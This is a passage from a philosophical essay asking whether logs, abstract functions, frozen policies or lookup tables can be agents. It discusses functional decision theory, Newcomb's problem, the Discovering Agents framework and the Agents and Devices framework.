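But even if causation is only correlation, the thermostat differs from the dust. An engineer who sees a reading of 19 can predict that the heater is on, today or next week, because the correlation is there before she looks for it. In the dust, a correlation appears only after somebody has picked out specks to match the states she already has in mind, and she can't use the first speck to predict where the second is. So a theory that reduces causation to correlation can still exclude the dust, as long as it ignores correlations that come from hand-picking.

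All this is a reason to deny that the closed book is an agent, since acting involves having effects. If experience requires causation, it is also a reason to deny that the book is conscious, but believers in the dust theory reject that requirement.

### A printed log of a complete run

A log is a harder case than the book because it records every state of a run. Suppose a printer attached to the thermostat prints a line every minute: 18, on; 19, on; 20, off; 19, on; 20, off. If a run were only a series of states in the right order, the printout would contain one.

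We can test this by changing a line. If someone had forced the heater off at minute 1, the room would have cooled and the next reading would have been 18. But if she changes "on" to "off" in the second line of the sheet, the 20 in the third line stays the same. The lines fit together because the thermostat and the room produced all of them, not because one line affects the next.

The case is less simple if there is no thermostat and a clerk works out the log in pencil. She looks at the 18, applies the rule, writes "on", and uses that line to calculate the next. Here the first line helps cause the second. If she had written 23 instead of 18, every line below would have been different. Her sheet is the working memory of a run in which she calculates what both the thermostat and the room do. Once she stops calculating, the lines no longer affect one another. A photocopy of the sheet has the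 same marks, but none of its lines ever helped cause another.

So two sheets with identical marks can differ in whether one line ever led to the next. This is an ordinary fact about their pasts, like the difference between a footprint and a perfect carved imitation. It still holds in a block universe, where the clerk's calculation occupies one afternoon and the finished sheet occupies the years that follow. The thermostat's rule was in operation during that afternoon, and afterward only a record of it remains.

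A log of a conversation with Einstein, like any recording, would also leave out how he would have answered other questions. Hofstadter's book determines those answers. In "Fiction", which Hofstadter and Dennett include in their anthology, Robert Nozick imagines that we are all characters in a novel. He wonders whether our independence from the author might consist only in what we would do in other circumstances, which the author may not know. By that standard, Einstein is more independent in the book than in the log, even though he has spoken more words in the log. But neither the book nor the log produces an answer to a new question until someone does the computing.

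### Is it wrong to write down suffering?

Moravec's Platonism has disturbing implications for moral standing. If every mind already exists in the abstract, running a simulation of someone in agony creates no new suffering, because the suffering "preexists" and the programmer merely looks on, as a novelist does. Moravec accepts this and even extends it to people in secure physical enclosures. He still thinks it is worse to mistreat a person than a character in a book, but only because physical actions are more likely to have bad consequences in our own future. He says, for example, that a tortured mind might escape from its simulation and cause trouble.

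Many people would take this as a reason to reject his premises. A prisoner's pain is just as bad even if the cell is soundproof and the torturer later forgets about it.

Egan's main regret about his novel is that he treated uncritically the idea of letting intelligent life evolve inside a simulation, since billions of sentient creatures would suffer and die along the way. That worry makes sense only if running the simulation adds suffering to the world. If the dust already contained all those lives, the creatures would suffer whether or not anyone ran the simulation.

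If a log records a simulated person's worst day, Moravec and someone who thinks that experience depends on a causal process can agree that printing a second copy of the log hurts no one. They disagree about running the simulation again. If experience depends on the process, a second run adds a second terrible day, while for Moravec it only gives us another way to observe the first.

It might be wrong to burn Einstein's book even if the book feels nothing and does nothing. If it is the only copy and a reader is ready to begin, burning it would take away Einstein's only chance to say anything more. That would wrong Einstein, or the people who wanted to talk to him, even if the book was never an agent. The case against burning it would be stronger if a reader had already started and had only stopped for the night, partway through one of his answers.

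## Can an abstract function make a decision?

The strongest theoretical reason to identify an agent with its function comes from decision theory, the study of what a rational agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. In 2009, Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in a post on LessWrong. Yudkowsky and Soares presented a closely related theory, usually called FDT, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). In FDT, a rational agent chooses the output of a fixed mathematical function rather than a physical act. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent chooses a whole policy. Several people or machines may compute the same function, and one choice then applies to all of them. This may suggest that the function itself makes the choice.

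### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A visitor faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the prediction was that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

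Causal decision theory compares the effects of the two acts. The visitor can't affect what is already in the box, so its probability of being full, *p*, is the same whatever she does:

- One box: *p* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*. But if the prediction varies with her choice, the expected values are very different:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
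- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Everyone accepts the arithmetic in both calculations, but people disagree about which one should guide the visitor. With these payoffs, the second calculation favours taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Evidential decision theory uses the second calculation because taking one box would be good news about what the box contains. Yudkowsky and Soares also take one box, but they think the evidential theory counts too many correlations. Suppose a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Not smoking would be good news about whether someone has the lesion, but it wouldn't protect them from cancer. In FDT, the prediction varies with the visitor's choice because the predictor worked out what the visitor's decision function would output. The lesion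 doesn't vary with the choice to smoke, because no such computation produced it.

The relation between the choice and the prediction is called subjunctive dependence. If two working calculators add 6288 and 1048, and one shows 7336, we can expect the other to show 7336 too, because both displays depend on the same sum. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on anything in common, so if one had been green, the other would still have been pink.

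The prisoner's dilemma with a twin is a purer case. Two people who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal reasoner defects, because that earns her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. A follower of FDT asks what their shared reasoning should conclude, and cooperates.

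*Free will and marble machines*, a personal blog post, reports an argument for choosing on behalf of both twins: "you are an algorithm, not an individual instance". On this view, only one entity chooses when the two bodies act, and it would be the function or something very like it.

### What does it mean to control a function's output?

A function's output for a given input can't change, so "control" needs some explaining. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine Fiona, who follows FDT exactly. She has beliefs *P*, a graph *G* of what depends on what, and an observation *x*. Her choice is:

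$$\text{FDT}(P, G, x) = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\text{FDT}(\underline{P}, \underline{G}, \underline{x}) = a)\big)$$

*V* is Fiona's payoff, and *do* means setting a variable to a value and recalculating everything that depends on it. The underlined expression is a variable in her model of the world that represents the output of her own procedure. She sets it to "one box" and calculates $990,000, then sets it to "both boxes" and calculates $11,000. The procedure returns "one box" because that gives the larger number.

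Fiona changes only the variable in her model, not the function, just as a chess player can imagine moving a bishop without touching it. The output depends on the comparison in the sense that the function computes it by making the comparison. If the transparent box contained $2,000,000, the same procedure would return "both boxes". But the function never had one output for Fiona's actual problem and then switched to another.

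Critics might still call Fiona deluded if she acts as though she controlled mathematics or the past. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a causal reasoner is in the same position if the world is deterministic. Suppose a robot follows causal decision theory and its program guarantees that it will take both boxes. To reach that decision, it has to imagine taking one box, which it was never going to do. They conclude that any principled objection to Fiona's control over her function's output also applies to the robot's control over its arm.

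Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, an essay that includes parts of his referee report on the paper, denies that causal theories have to imagine anything impossible. When we ask what would happen if the robot took one box, we can imagine a robot whose decision function outputs "one box", and someone could have built such a robot. Fiona's case is different because nobody could have made her function give a different output for the same input.

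The two deliberations also differ in what they cause. The robot's calculation makes its arm move. Fiona's calculation makes her arm move too, but it doesn't cause the function to have its value. Her control over the output amounts to finding out what it is, through the same process by which she decides.

### Entries that nobody uses

A variant of Newcomb's problem gives the function a bigger role. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if she predicts that the visitor would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Fiona sees both boxes full and leaves the $1,000. If her policy had paired "full" with "take both", she would probably have seen an empty box. She would then never have acted on the pair (full, take both), although it would help explain why she didn't get the million.

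Blackmail can work in the same way. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares' examples, a blackmailer can start a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage unless the victim sends $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. When Fiona is the victim, her policy is to refuse, so the blackmailer usually leaves her alone. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, refusing costs Fiona $900 on average, and paying would cost $1,000. If the error rate were above 0.1%, Fiona would pay.

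Some supporters of updateless theories go further and identify the agent with its algorithm, because the policy affects which instances exist as well as what they do. They imagine rooms numbered 1 to 5 that could each hold a copy of the same person. Every copy writes the same number on a blackboard. The organiser has predicted that number and fills only the rooms whose numbers are within one of it. The policy "write 3" therefore leads to copies in rooms 2, 3 and 4, while "write 1" leads to copies only in rooms 1 and 2. No copy can have brought itself into existence, so the algorithm seems a better candidate for the one who chose.

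But the organiser filled the rooms, and she did so because of a prediction based on something physical, such as a brain scan or a copy of the program. The same is true of the predictor who leaves the box empty and the blackmailer who doesn't bother to write. In each case the function helps explain what happened without causing it.

### Does FDT need the function to be an agent?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't say that an abstract function makes decisions. Their agents are people and machines that implement functions, such as Fiona, who has a body and is the one who gets rich. They write that they speak of a logical object "only to simplify exposition", and they profess "agnosticism about the metaphysical status of computations".

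MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, make it easier to see what the theory requires. They separate two ingredients of FDT. One is updatelessness, which means choosing a decision rule without first taking the current observation into account. The other is a logical notion of causation, in which a change to one's decision rule also changes the rule of anyone running the same code. Combining the ingredients in different ways gives different theories:

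| Theory | What the reasoner compares | Newcomb | Both boxes transparent | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | effects of each act | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Evidential | news that each act would bring | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | effects of having each rule | one box | one box | defect |
| Updateless evidential | news that having each rule would bring | one box | one box | cooperate |
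| FDT | consequences of the rule wherever it operates | one box | one box | cooperate |

In updateless causal theory, a decision rule is a physical fact about one visitor, like the number 20 stored in a thermostat's chip. The predictor examined that visitor, so a different rule would have led to a different prediction through ordinary causation. That causal link is enough for the theory to recommend taking one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem. A system can therefore choose a policy for itself without being that policy.

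Only the twin case requires more, and updateless evidential decision theory gives FDT's answer there without using logical causation. MacDermott and colleagues think the theory is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to differ only on problems like the smoking lesion, and philosophers question whether those problems are well defined. They also point out that an evidential reasoner needn't ask whether she is choosing only for herself, here and now, or for everyone like her in similar situations, because evidence about one is evidence about the other.

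### Is the predictor's simulation a second agent?

Suppose the predictor runs an exact copy of the visitor's decision program on Monday, with a description of the boxes as input. The copy outputs "one box", and the predictor puts in the million. On Tuesday the visitor goes through the same steps and takes one box.

The simulation could well be a second agent in the minimal sense, since it receives an input and its output affects what the predictor does. It also has its own history. If a power failure stops the simulation on Monday, the visitor still makes her choice on Tuesday. Saying that only one entity chooses repeats the mistake about the two warehouse robots that share a policy.

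The mistake is easy to make because "choice" can mean either the option chosen or the event of choosing it. Two pupils who each add 6288 and 1048 do two calculations and get the same answer. Similarly, the visitor and the simulation choose the same option in two separate events, and FDT requires only that the option be the same.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor to use a mental model or notes on scratch paper, and she might even prove from the program's text that it will return "one box". Fiona's calculation comes out the same even though only the visitor then runs the function.

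If there is a running simulation, a causal reasoner may have a reason of her own to take one box. Suppose she can't tell whether she is the visitor or the simulation, gives each a probability of one half, and cares only about how much money the visitor gets. If she is the simulation, choosing one box causes the visitor to gain $1,000,000. If she is the visitor, it costs $1,000. The expected gain is:

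$$0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 499{,}500$$

Some critics reply that they know they are conscious and can stipulate that the simulation isn't. A defender can answer that if the visitor can tell the difference, she may act on it, which would make the simulation a poor guide to what she will do.

A reader of Schwarz's essay relayed a bolder version of this argument, in which a person holding a blackmail letter may be a merely hypothetical version of herself. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He seems right, because a simulation is at least running somewhere, whereas a hypothetical person in a blackmailer's reasoning has received no letter and has nothing to decide.

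Another reader gave the example of three identical autopilots that control a plane by majority vote, to guard against a cosmic ray corrupting one of them. When two autopilots agree, the third's command has no effect. An autopilot that reasons causally would therefore find every command equally good, except in the unlikely event that the other two have failed, when it should divert to the nearest airport. So all three might divert on an ordinary flight. An autopilot that reasons functionally would assume that all three give the same command, but the reader thought FDT would have its own problems here and would crash the plane.

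Schwarz didn't see why it would. He thought the system was badly designed, and that each autopilot should decide as if the others weren't there. But he admitted that a similar case with three human pilots was perplexing, since they seem to choose wrongly if they follow causal decision theory.

The autopilots give us good reason to reason about a shared function, but also to distinguish it from the devices that run it. Three devices are safer than one because they can fail separately. A cosmic ray can hit a device but not a function, and if only the function made decisions, there would be no faulty decision-maker to outvote.

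### Are two systems computing the same function?

FDT needs facts about whether the predictor's model and the visitor compute the same function. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there are no such facts. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. If the sign means what it means here, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer ours gives. If the sign marks positive numbers, the two calculators do the same sums in different notation. The foreign calculator's physical process is the same on either reading. So by choosing how to read the simulation's output, we could make FDT recommend either one box or two.

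This problem is harder to avoid than the similar one about which policy a thermostat runs. The physical effect on the room is enough to settle that question, but applying FDT requires comparing systems with different outputs, such as a visitor's moving arm and a mark on a predictor's screen.

A defender can reply that Fiona only needs to know whether an assumption about her own output lets her work out the other algorithm's output, not whether the two algorithms are "really" the same. The foreign calculator passes this test, because anyone who knows that ours shows 7336 can infer that the foreign one shows −7336. Similarly, suppose Fiona's twin runs on a programming language that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters. If Fiona can prove that translating a program between the two languages never changes what it does, she can infer that her twin will cooperate if she does.

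That is a good answer where a proof is available. But if every kind of inference counts, the smoking lesion problem arises again, because learning that one's function outputs "smoke" would be a reason to expect the lesion. Defenders therefore have to allow inferences from mathematics while excluding those from statistics, and many real predictions mix the two. Nobody has explained how far the output of a robot running version 7 of a program should vary with the output of a robot running version 6.

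A predictor can do better than chance without modelling anyone's reasoning. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, so the predictor needs to know only the visitor's nationality. FDT would apparently treat the link between nationality and choice as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill reports Abram Demski's suggestion that FDT's supporters could accept this result, but he thinks they would then lose much of their motivation for the theory, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her predictions.

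He also worries about accidental matches. If some process in the US economy happened to have the same structure as Fiona's algorithm, imagining a different output would mean imagining a different economy. Causal conditions on implementation should exclude most such matches, but they won't help with the foreign calculator.

### Supposing the impossible

Even if we know which function Fiona computes, asking what would happen if it had a different output is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 weren't 7336. Schwarz points out that mathematicians normally accept whatever follows from an impossible supposition, and in standard logic everything follows from one. On that reasoning, if FDT recommended both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million and a round square.

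He also asks how much else should change if we suppose that FDT answers one problem differently. FDT answers many problems, and it isn't clear whether we can hold its other answers fixed.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians are comfortable reasoning about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Fiona also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a prediction would change if her output did. But the comparison with mathematicians works best while the answer is unknown, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe Fiona as almost certain that she will take one box.

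Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares don't use a supposition that could be true, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses one box in this problem". Their paper does consider a similar variant, in which an agent asks what would happen if she used a different function. They reject it because the predictor predicts the function the agent actually uses, so she would still have to imagine that function behaving differently. This reply may not work against Schwarz's version. If the visitor had been a different kind of agent all along, the predictor would have examined that agent and made a different prediction. The visitor would run a different function, as a thermostat does when someone resets it from 20 to 22, but no function would have to change its output.

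MacDermott and colleagues find another problem, which would remain even if impossible suppositions made sense. A causal reasoner can learn what her acts would do from an experiment that randomly assigns acts to similar agents, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignments. An evidential reasoner can learn by watching what happens to similar agents. A functional reasoner needs to know what the world would be like if every instance of her code behaved differently, and nobody can yet say how she could find this out, even in principle. Installing new code in every copy wouldn't help, because it would change which program the machines run, not what the old program outputs.

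Defenders of FDT reply that causal graphs have shaky foundations too, since it is hard to define an intervention without already relying on the idea of a cause. That may be so, but doctors can run a drug trial without settling the definition, whereas nobody knows how to run the corresponding trial for a function.

### Who pays when the prediction is wrong?

MacAskill describes a case in which following the best policy is fatal. You choose between two open boxes, Left and Right. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but a long-dead predictor put a bomb in it if a simulation of you chose Right. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. You find a note from her saying that she predicted Right, so there is a bomb in Left.

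FDT recommends Left. As a policy, Left carries a one in 10²⁴ risk of death, while Right almost always costs $100, so Left does better unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. But you have read the note, so you know you will burn if you take Left. MacAskill argues that someone who knows exactly what each option will lead to should take the better one.

One of Schwarz's readers defended FDT against similar examples by arguing that they are impossible or very unlikely, so FDT's followers still do better overall. Schwarz agreed that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average. But he denied that average success is the right test, and compared using it to asking which decision rule an engineer should build into a machine.

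An engineer who expects to build a trillion machines may sensibly choose the policy "take Left", accepting that one of them might explode. She is an agent choosing a policy, and each machine is a separate thing that runs it. The policy itself is an abstract function and is never at risk. If it were the agent, it would be hard to explain why the bomb is bad for anyone.

### Must an agent be its first algorithm?

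Some people who take updateless theories seriously reject the idea that an agent is the algorithm it started with. An agent may build a better algorithm and hand over its work. An agent's goals may also lie partly outside its code. Suppose a program's only instruction is to carry out the wishes in a sealed letter. Nobody can tell from the code what the program's goal is, and the program itself has to open the letter to find out.

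One reply is to count the original program, the part that evaluates it and the part that writes its replacement as a single larger algorithm. This works if we can list all the parts in advance. But a program that follows instructions it finds in its surroundings treats data as code, and there may be no limit to what it will read. If we include everything it could read, the algorithm grows to cover the whole environment. Whatever the agent did would then count as that algorithm's output, so the agent could never disagree with its algorithm or try to replace it. If we include less, we have to decide where the code ends and the data begins, and the answer can depend on how we describe the system.

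## Is running a policy enough to make an agent?

Max H thinks only running systems can be agents, but he doesn't think all of them are. Since we can describe even a stone as running a simple policy, most definitions of "agent" require something more. Depending on the definition, the extra requirement concerns a system's behaviour, its inner workings, how it came about, or how somebody describes it.

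*Discovering Agents* offers one of the more precise proposals, that an agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm sets the price it expects to be most profitable, so it would choose another if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this proposal, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

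### A mouse on ice

The main example in the paper is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. There is cheese in the right square with probability *q* = 0.9, and otherwise in the left one. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by not slipping when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

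$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

Choosing left works only 30% of the time, so the mouse should choose right.

The model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each also has a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanism is *p* for the position, *q* for getting the cheese, and the mouse's decision rule for the choice. To test for agency, an experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the decision rule changes. If she usually puts the cheese on the left, so that *q* is 0.1, choosing right gets the cheese 30% of the time and choosing left gets it 70%. A mouse that knows this will switch to the left. It will also switch if she leaves *q* unchanged and makes the ice so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25.

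The mouse needs a way to find out about the change. *Discovering Agents* supposes that the mouse goes on the ice many times, so it can learn from earlier rounds. If the experimenter secretly moves the cheese in a single round, after the mouse has formed its habits, its failure to respond isn't evidence against its being an agent.

Responding to a change isn't enough either. Suppose the mouse's whiskers twitch towards whichever side smells of cheese. This doesn't count as a decision, because they would still twitch that way even if it had no effect on anything. The mouse's choice does count as a decision, because if the experimenter carried the mouse to a random square whatever it chose, the mouse would have no reason to let the location of the cheese affect its choice.

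A similar check separates what the mouse wants from its means of getting it. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the slipperiness of the ice. The mouse therefore cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

### The altered heater

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn it on when the room gets cold, which makes the room even colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have designed a different thermostat. *Discovering Agents* concludes that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

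Similarly, in reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent, while the learnt policy generally isn't. If someone swaps a trained robot's left and right controls, its frozen policy will usually go on giving the old commands, but training with the swapped controls would have produced a different policy. According to *Discovering Agents*, this shows that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

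This doesn't make a function an agent, because a training process is also a running system, in which a computer tries actions, receives rewards and changes the network's weights.

It is harder to accept that the thermostat and its creation process form an agent. Leventov points out that most readers think of agents as physical systems and may find it odd to combine a device with its creation. This also seems to count too many things as agents. If people's knees bent the other way, carpenters would make different chairs, so a chair and its carpenter would together be an agent. That may be true, but only because the carpenter does all the adapting. It seems more natural to say that the thermostat's designers are agents and that the thermostat carries out a decision they made earlier. After they die, nobody may be left to respond to a change in the heater, although it will still be true that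 they *would have* designed the thermostat differently.

### Who decides what the policy is?

One commenter on *Discovering Agents* objected that the paper's test works only after someone has divided a system into ordinary variables and mechanisms. It isn't obvious how to divide an animal this way. The commenter asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. The commenter doubted that such questions have objectively right answers.

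One of the paper's researchers replied that a spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. On this view, the reflex reflects a decision by evolution, much as the thermostat reflects a decision by its designers. The researcher also hoped to say more about "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves rather than merely inheriting their agency from evolution, design or training. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify. These were "half-developed thoughts", but a proper agent seems much closer to what most people mean by an agent than a thermostat plus its designers does.

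The reply also mentioned a method in the paper's appendix for finding the mechanisms. Suppose a program repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and sees what it wins. Its rule for the second round depends on what it picked and won in the first, so changing how the machines pay out changes the later rule. If we leave the first round's pick and winnings out of the model and merge the two rounds, the model has a direct link from the payout mechanism to the decision rule, which is the link the test for agency checks for.

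A modeller still has to choose the ordinary variables, and the choice affects the result. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. If the model includes all three, the blueprint comes out as a decision and correct readings as the goal. If the modeller leaves out only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If she leaves out only the correctness of the readings, the thermometer becomes the goal. These answers are consistent, since a designer chooses a blueprint to get a certain thermometer and wants the thermometer for its correct readings. But the method's output is not a complete list of the agents and goals in the world.

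### Can a frozen policy adapt?

A frozen policy can respond to a change in what its actions do if its input includes what happened earlier. Suppose that on a hot day a room warms by one degree a minute when the rewired heater is off and cools by one degree a minute when it is on. If the room starts at 18°C, the ordinary thermostat turns the heater on, and the temperature falls to 17, 16, 15 and so on.

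We can give the thermostat a little memory. It stores its last reading, its last output, and a note of which setting warms the room, initially "on". If the temperature moves the opposite way from what the note implies, the thermostat changes the note to the other setting.

| Minute | Reading | Setting that warms the room, according to the note | Output | Effect on the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
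| 0 | 18°C | on | on | cools to 17°C |
| 1 | 17°C | off | off | warms to 18°C |
| 2 | 18°C | off | off | warms to 19°C |
| 3 | 19°C | off | off | warms to 20°C |
| 4 | 20°C | off | on | cools to 19°C |

After that, the room goes back and forth between 19 and 20 even though nobody has changed the program. But the thermostat can easily make errors. If someone opens a window on a freezing day while a normal heater is on, the room may cool, and the thermostat will wrongly operate as if the heater worked in reverse.

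Whether this thermostat adapted its policy depends on how we define the policy. If it is a rule from the current reading to an output, it changed, because 18 led to "on" at minute 0 and to "off" at minute 2. But if it is a function from whole histories to outputs, it stayed the same, since it always paired the history 18 with "on" and the history 18, 17, 18 with "off". *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about policies in general. We can treat any change in a policy's output as adaptation, or we can say that the policy never adapts because it always gives the same action for the same input.

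The method of merging rounds suggests that this thermostat passes the test, since its later rule depends on the results of earlier outputs. If so, an ordinary frozen policy fails because it doesn't respond to evidence about what its actions do, not because its parameters have stopped changing. *Discovering Agents* is consistent with this, because it says only that a learnt policy "in general" won't be an agent.

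A neural network with frozen weights can in principle do the same within its *context*, the earlier inputs that it can still take into account. Engineers can encourage this by varying what the actions do from one training episode to the next, so that the network does well only if it works out their effects each time. To test whether a particular network has learned to do this, one could swap the effects of two of its actions without warning, keep its weights fixed, and see whether its choices recover. Recovery would show that it can adapt to that change, but it might still fail if a third action's effect changed.

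A reviewer of Turner's post reached a similar conclusion from two other definitions of an agent. Under the first, an agent learns models of its environment, uses them to plan towards a goal, and carries out the plans. Under the second, an agent is a system that pursues a goal effectively in an unknown environment, so it must do well in many different environments. A reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps learning is a good candidate under both definitions, although it can fail if it learns badly. A trained policy may be useless outside its original environment, so the reviewer thought that whether it is an agent depends on whether it can do reinforcement learning within its context, which is "far from obvious".

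The thermostat with a memory barely meets either definition, because its model of the world is a single note and it can handle only two kinds of heater. Still, it shows that a system needs very little to pass the altered-heater test.

### What if the policy is a lookup table?

The reviewer's definitions conflict over a system that does well everywhere without any models or plans. The philosopher Ned Block described such a system in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), a machine that holds typed conversations. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. The judge might find it thoughtful and funny. Block argues that it is no more intelligent than a toaster and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.

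Nobody will ever build this machine at full size. If the judge has only 100 possible inputs at each turn, the tenth turn alone needs 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ entries, one for each history of ten inputs. At 100 bytes per entry, they would take up ten billion terabytes. The fortieth turn needs 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Block is arguing against the idea that intelligence consists in a capacity for intelligent behaviour. If that idea is meant to say what intelligence *is*, a coherent counterexample counts against it even if the machine is physically impossible to build.

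The program in the thermostat with a memory is small enough to replace with a real table. If the readings are whole degrees from 10 to 30, there are 21⁵ = 4,084,101 histories of five readings, and a cheap chip can store an output for each. Like the program, the table gives "on" for 18 and "off" for 18 followed by 17. If someone rewires the heater, the chip with the table handles the change as well as the chip with the program.

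An experimenter who alters the heater and watches the outputs can't tell the two chips apart, so they should be equally good candidates for agency by the test in *Discovering Agents*. The chip that runs the program is a slightly better candidate under the definition that requires models and plans, because it stores information about how the heater works and uses it to pick an output, while the chip with the table only looks up the right row. So if inner workings matter, knowing which function a machine computes isn't enough to tell whether it is an agent.

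In "GAZP vs. GLUT" (2008), an essay about consciousness, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a giant lookup table (GLUT) that answered as a person would is far too improbable to have come about by chance. Something must have worked out the entries, and he thinks we should look there for the mind behind the answers. *Discovering Agents* similarly looks to a thermostat's designers. The programmers of Block's machine also had to do their thinking in advance, finding replies for 10²⁰ histories at the tenth turn, although any one conversation uses only one of them.

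This explains why the replies are so good, but the programmers are absent when the judge types. Similarly, an officer might carry sealed orders for every possible situation, all written by a general who has since died. The general made the decisions, and a court would rightly blame him for a criminal order. But the enemy has to deal with the officer and his orders exactly as if the general were alive, because predicting what will happen next doesn't depend on when the thinking took place.

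### Agents and devices

Daniel Dennett calls it the *intentional stance* when we predict something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He contrasts this with the *physical stance*, in which we use the laws of physics. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between two such stances into a calculation. An observer compares two kinds of explanation for a system's outputs. In one, the system is a device that follows a rule from inputs to outputs. In the other, it is an agent that pursues a goal and occasionally makes mistakes. If the observer starts by giving each kind a probability of one half, then after seeing the outputs:

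$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{outputs}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

*M*_g is the outputs' average probability under the agent explanations, with more weight on explanations that the observer considered more likely beforehand. *M*_d is the corresponding average for devices.

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as an agent, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is too low, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play at a high level without searching through future moves. Describing it as a device would mostly mean listing a huge number of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. So even a purely reactive system can be easier to understand as an agent.

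Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device picks its next move based on its last move and what is in front of it. There are 24 combinations of these and 4 possible moves, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. An agent takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, apart from mistakes. The scores below are negative log probabilities, so lower is better. A difference of 1 means one kind of explanation made the path about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

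| Path | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Turning whenever there is a wall in front | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
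| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device (probability 0.92) |

The result depends heavily on the observer. The path that changes direction scores 30.3 when the observer allows for agents that switch goals partway. If the observer considers only agents with a fixed goal, the score rises to 92.1, and the same path looks like the work of a device. The system that turned at walls might also have looked more like an agent if the list of goals had included "avoid walls". Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and describe the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

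Their formalism also represents devices and agents' policies as the same kind of mathematical object, a function from histories to probabilities of outputs. A single function can therefore be listed among the devices as a rule and among the agents' policies as the best way to reach a goal, so the function by itself is neither a device nor an agent.

*Discovering Agents* raises two objections to this approach. If a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is already too short for a goal to describe more briefly. And the method considers only what a system actually does, so the rock that happens to fit the pipe could count as an agent.

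The comparison also depends on which programs the observer allows as devices. If any program is allowed, one of them is a planner that can work out the best action for any given goal. Describing an agent as a device then takes at most a fixed number of bits more than describing it as an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to slow programs, which penalizes planners. But agent explanations aren't penalized for their planning, so everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, the researchers propose a further penalty on agents. It is hard to see any of these settings as the single correct way to penalize planning.

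### Reading beliefs into a machine

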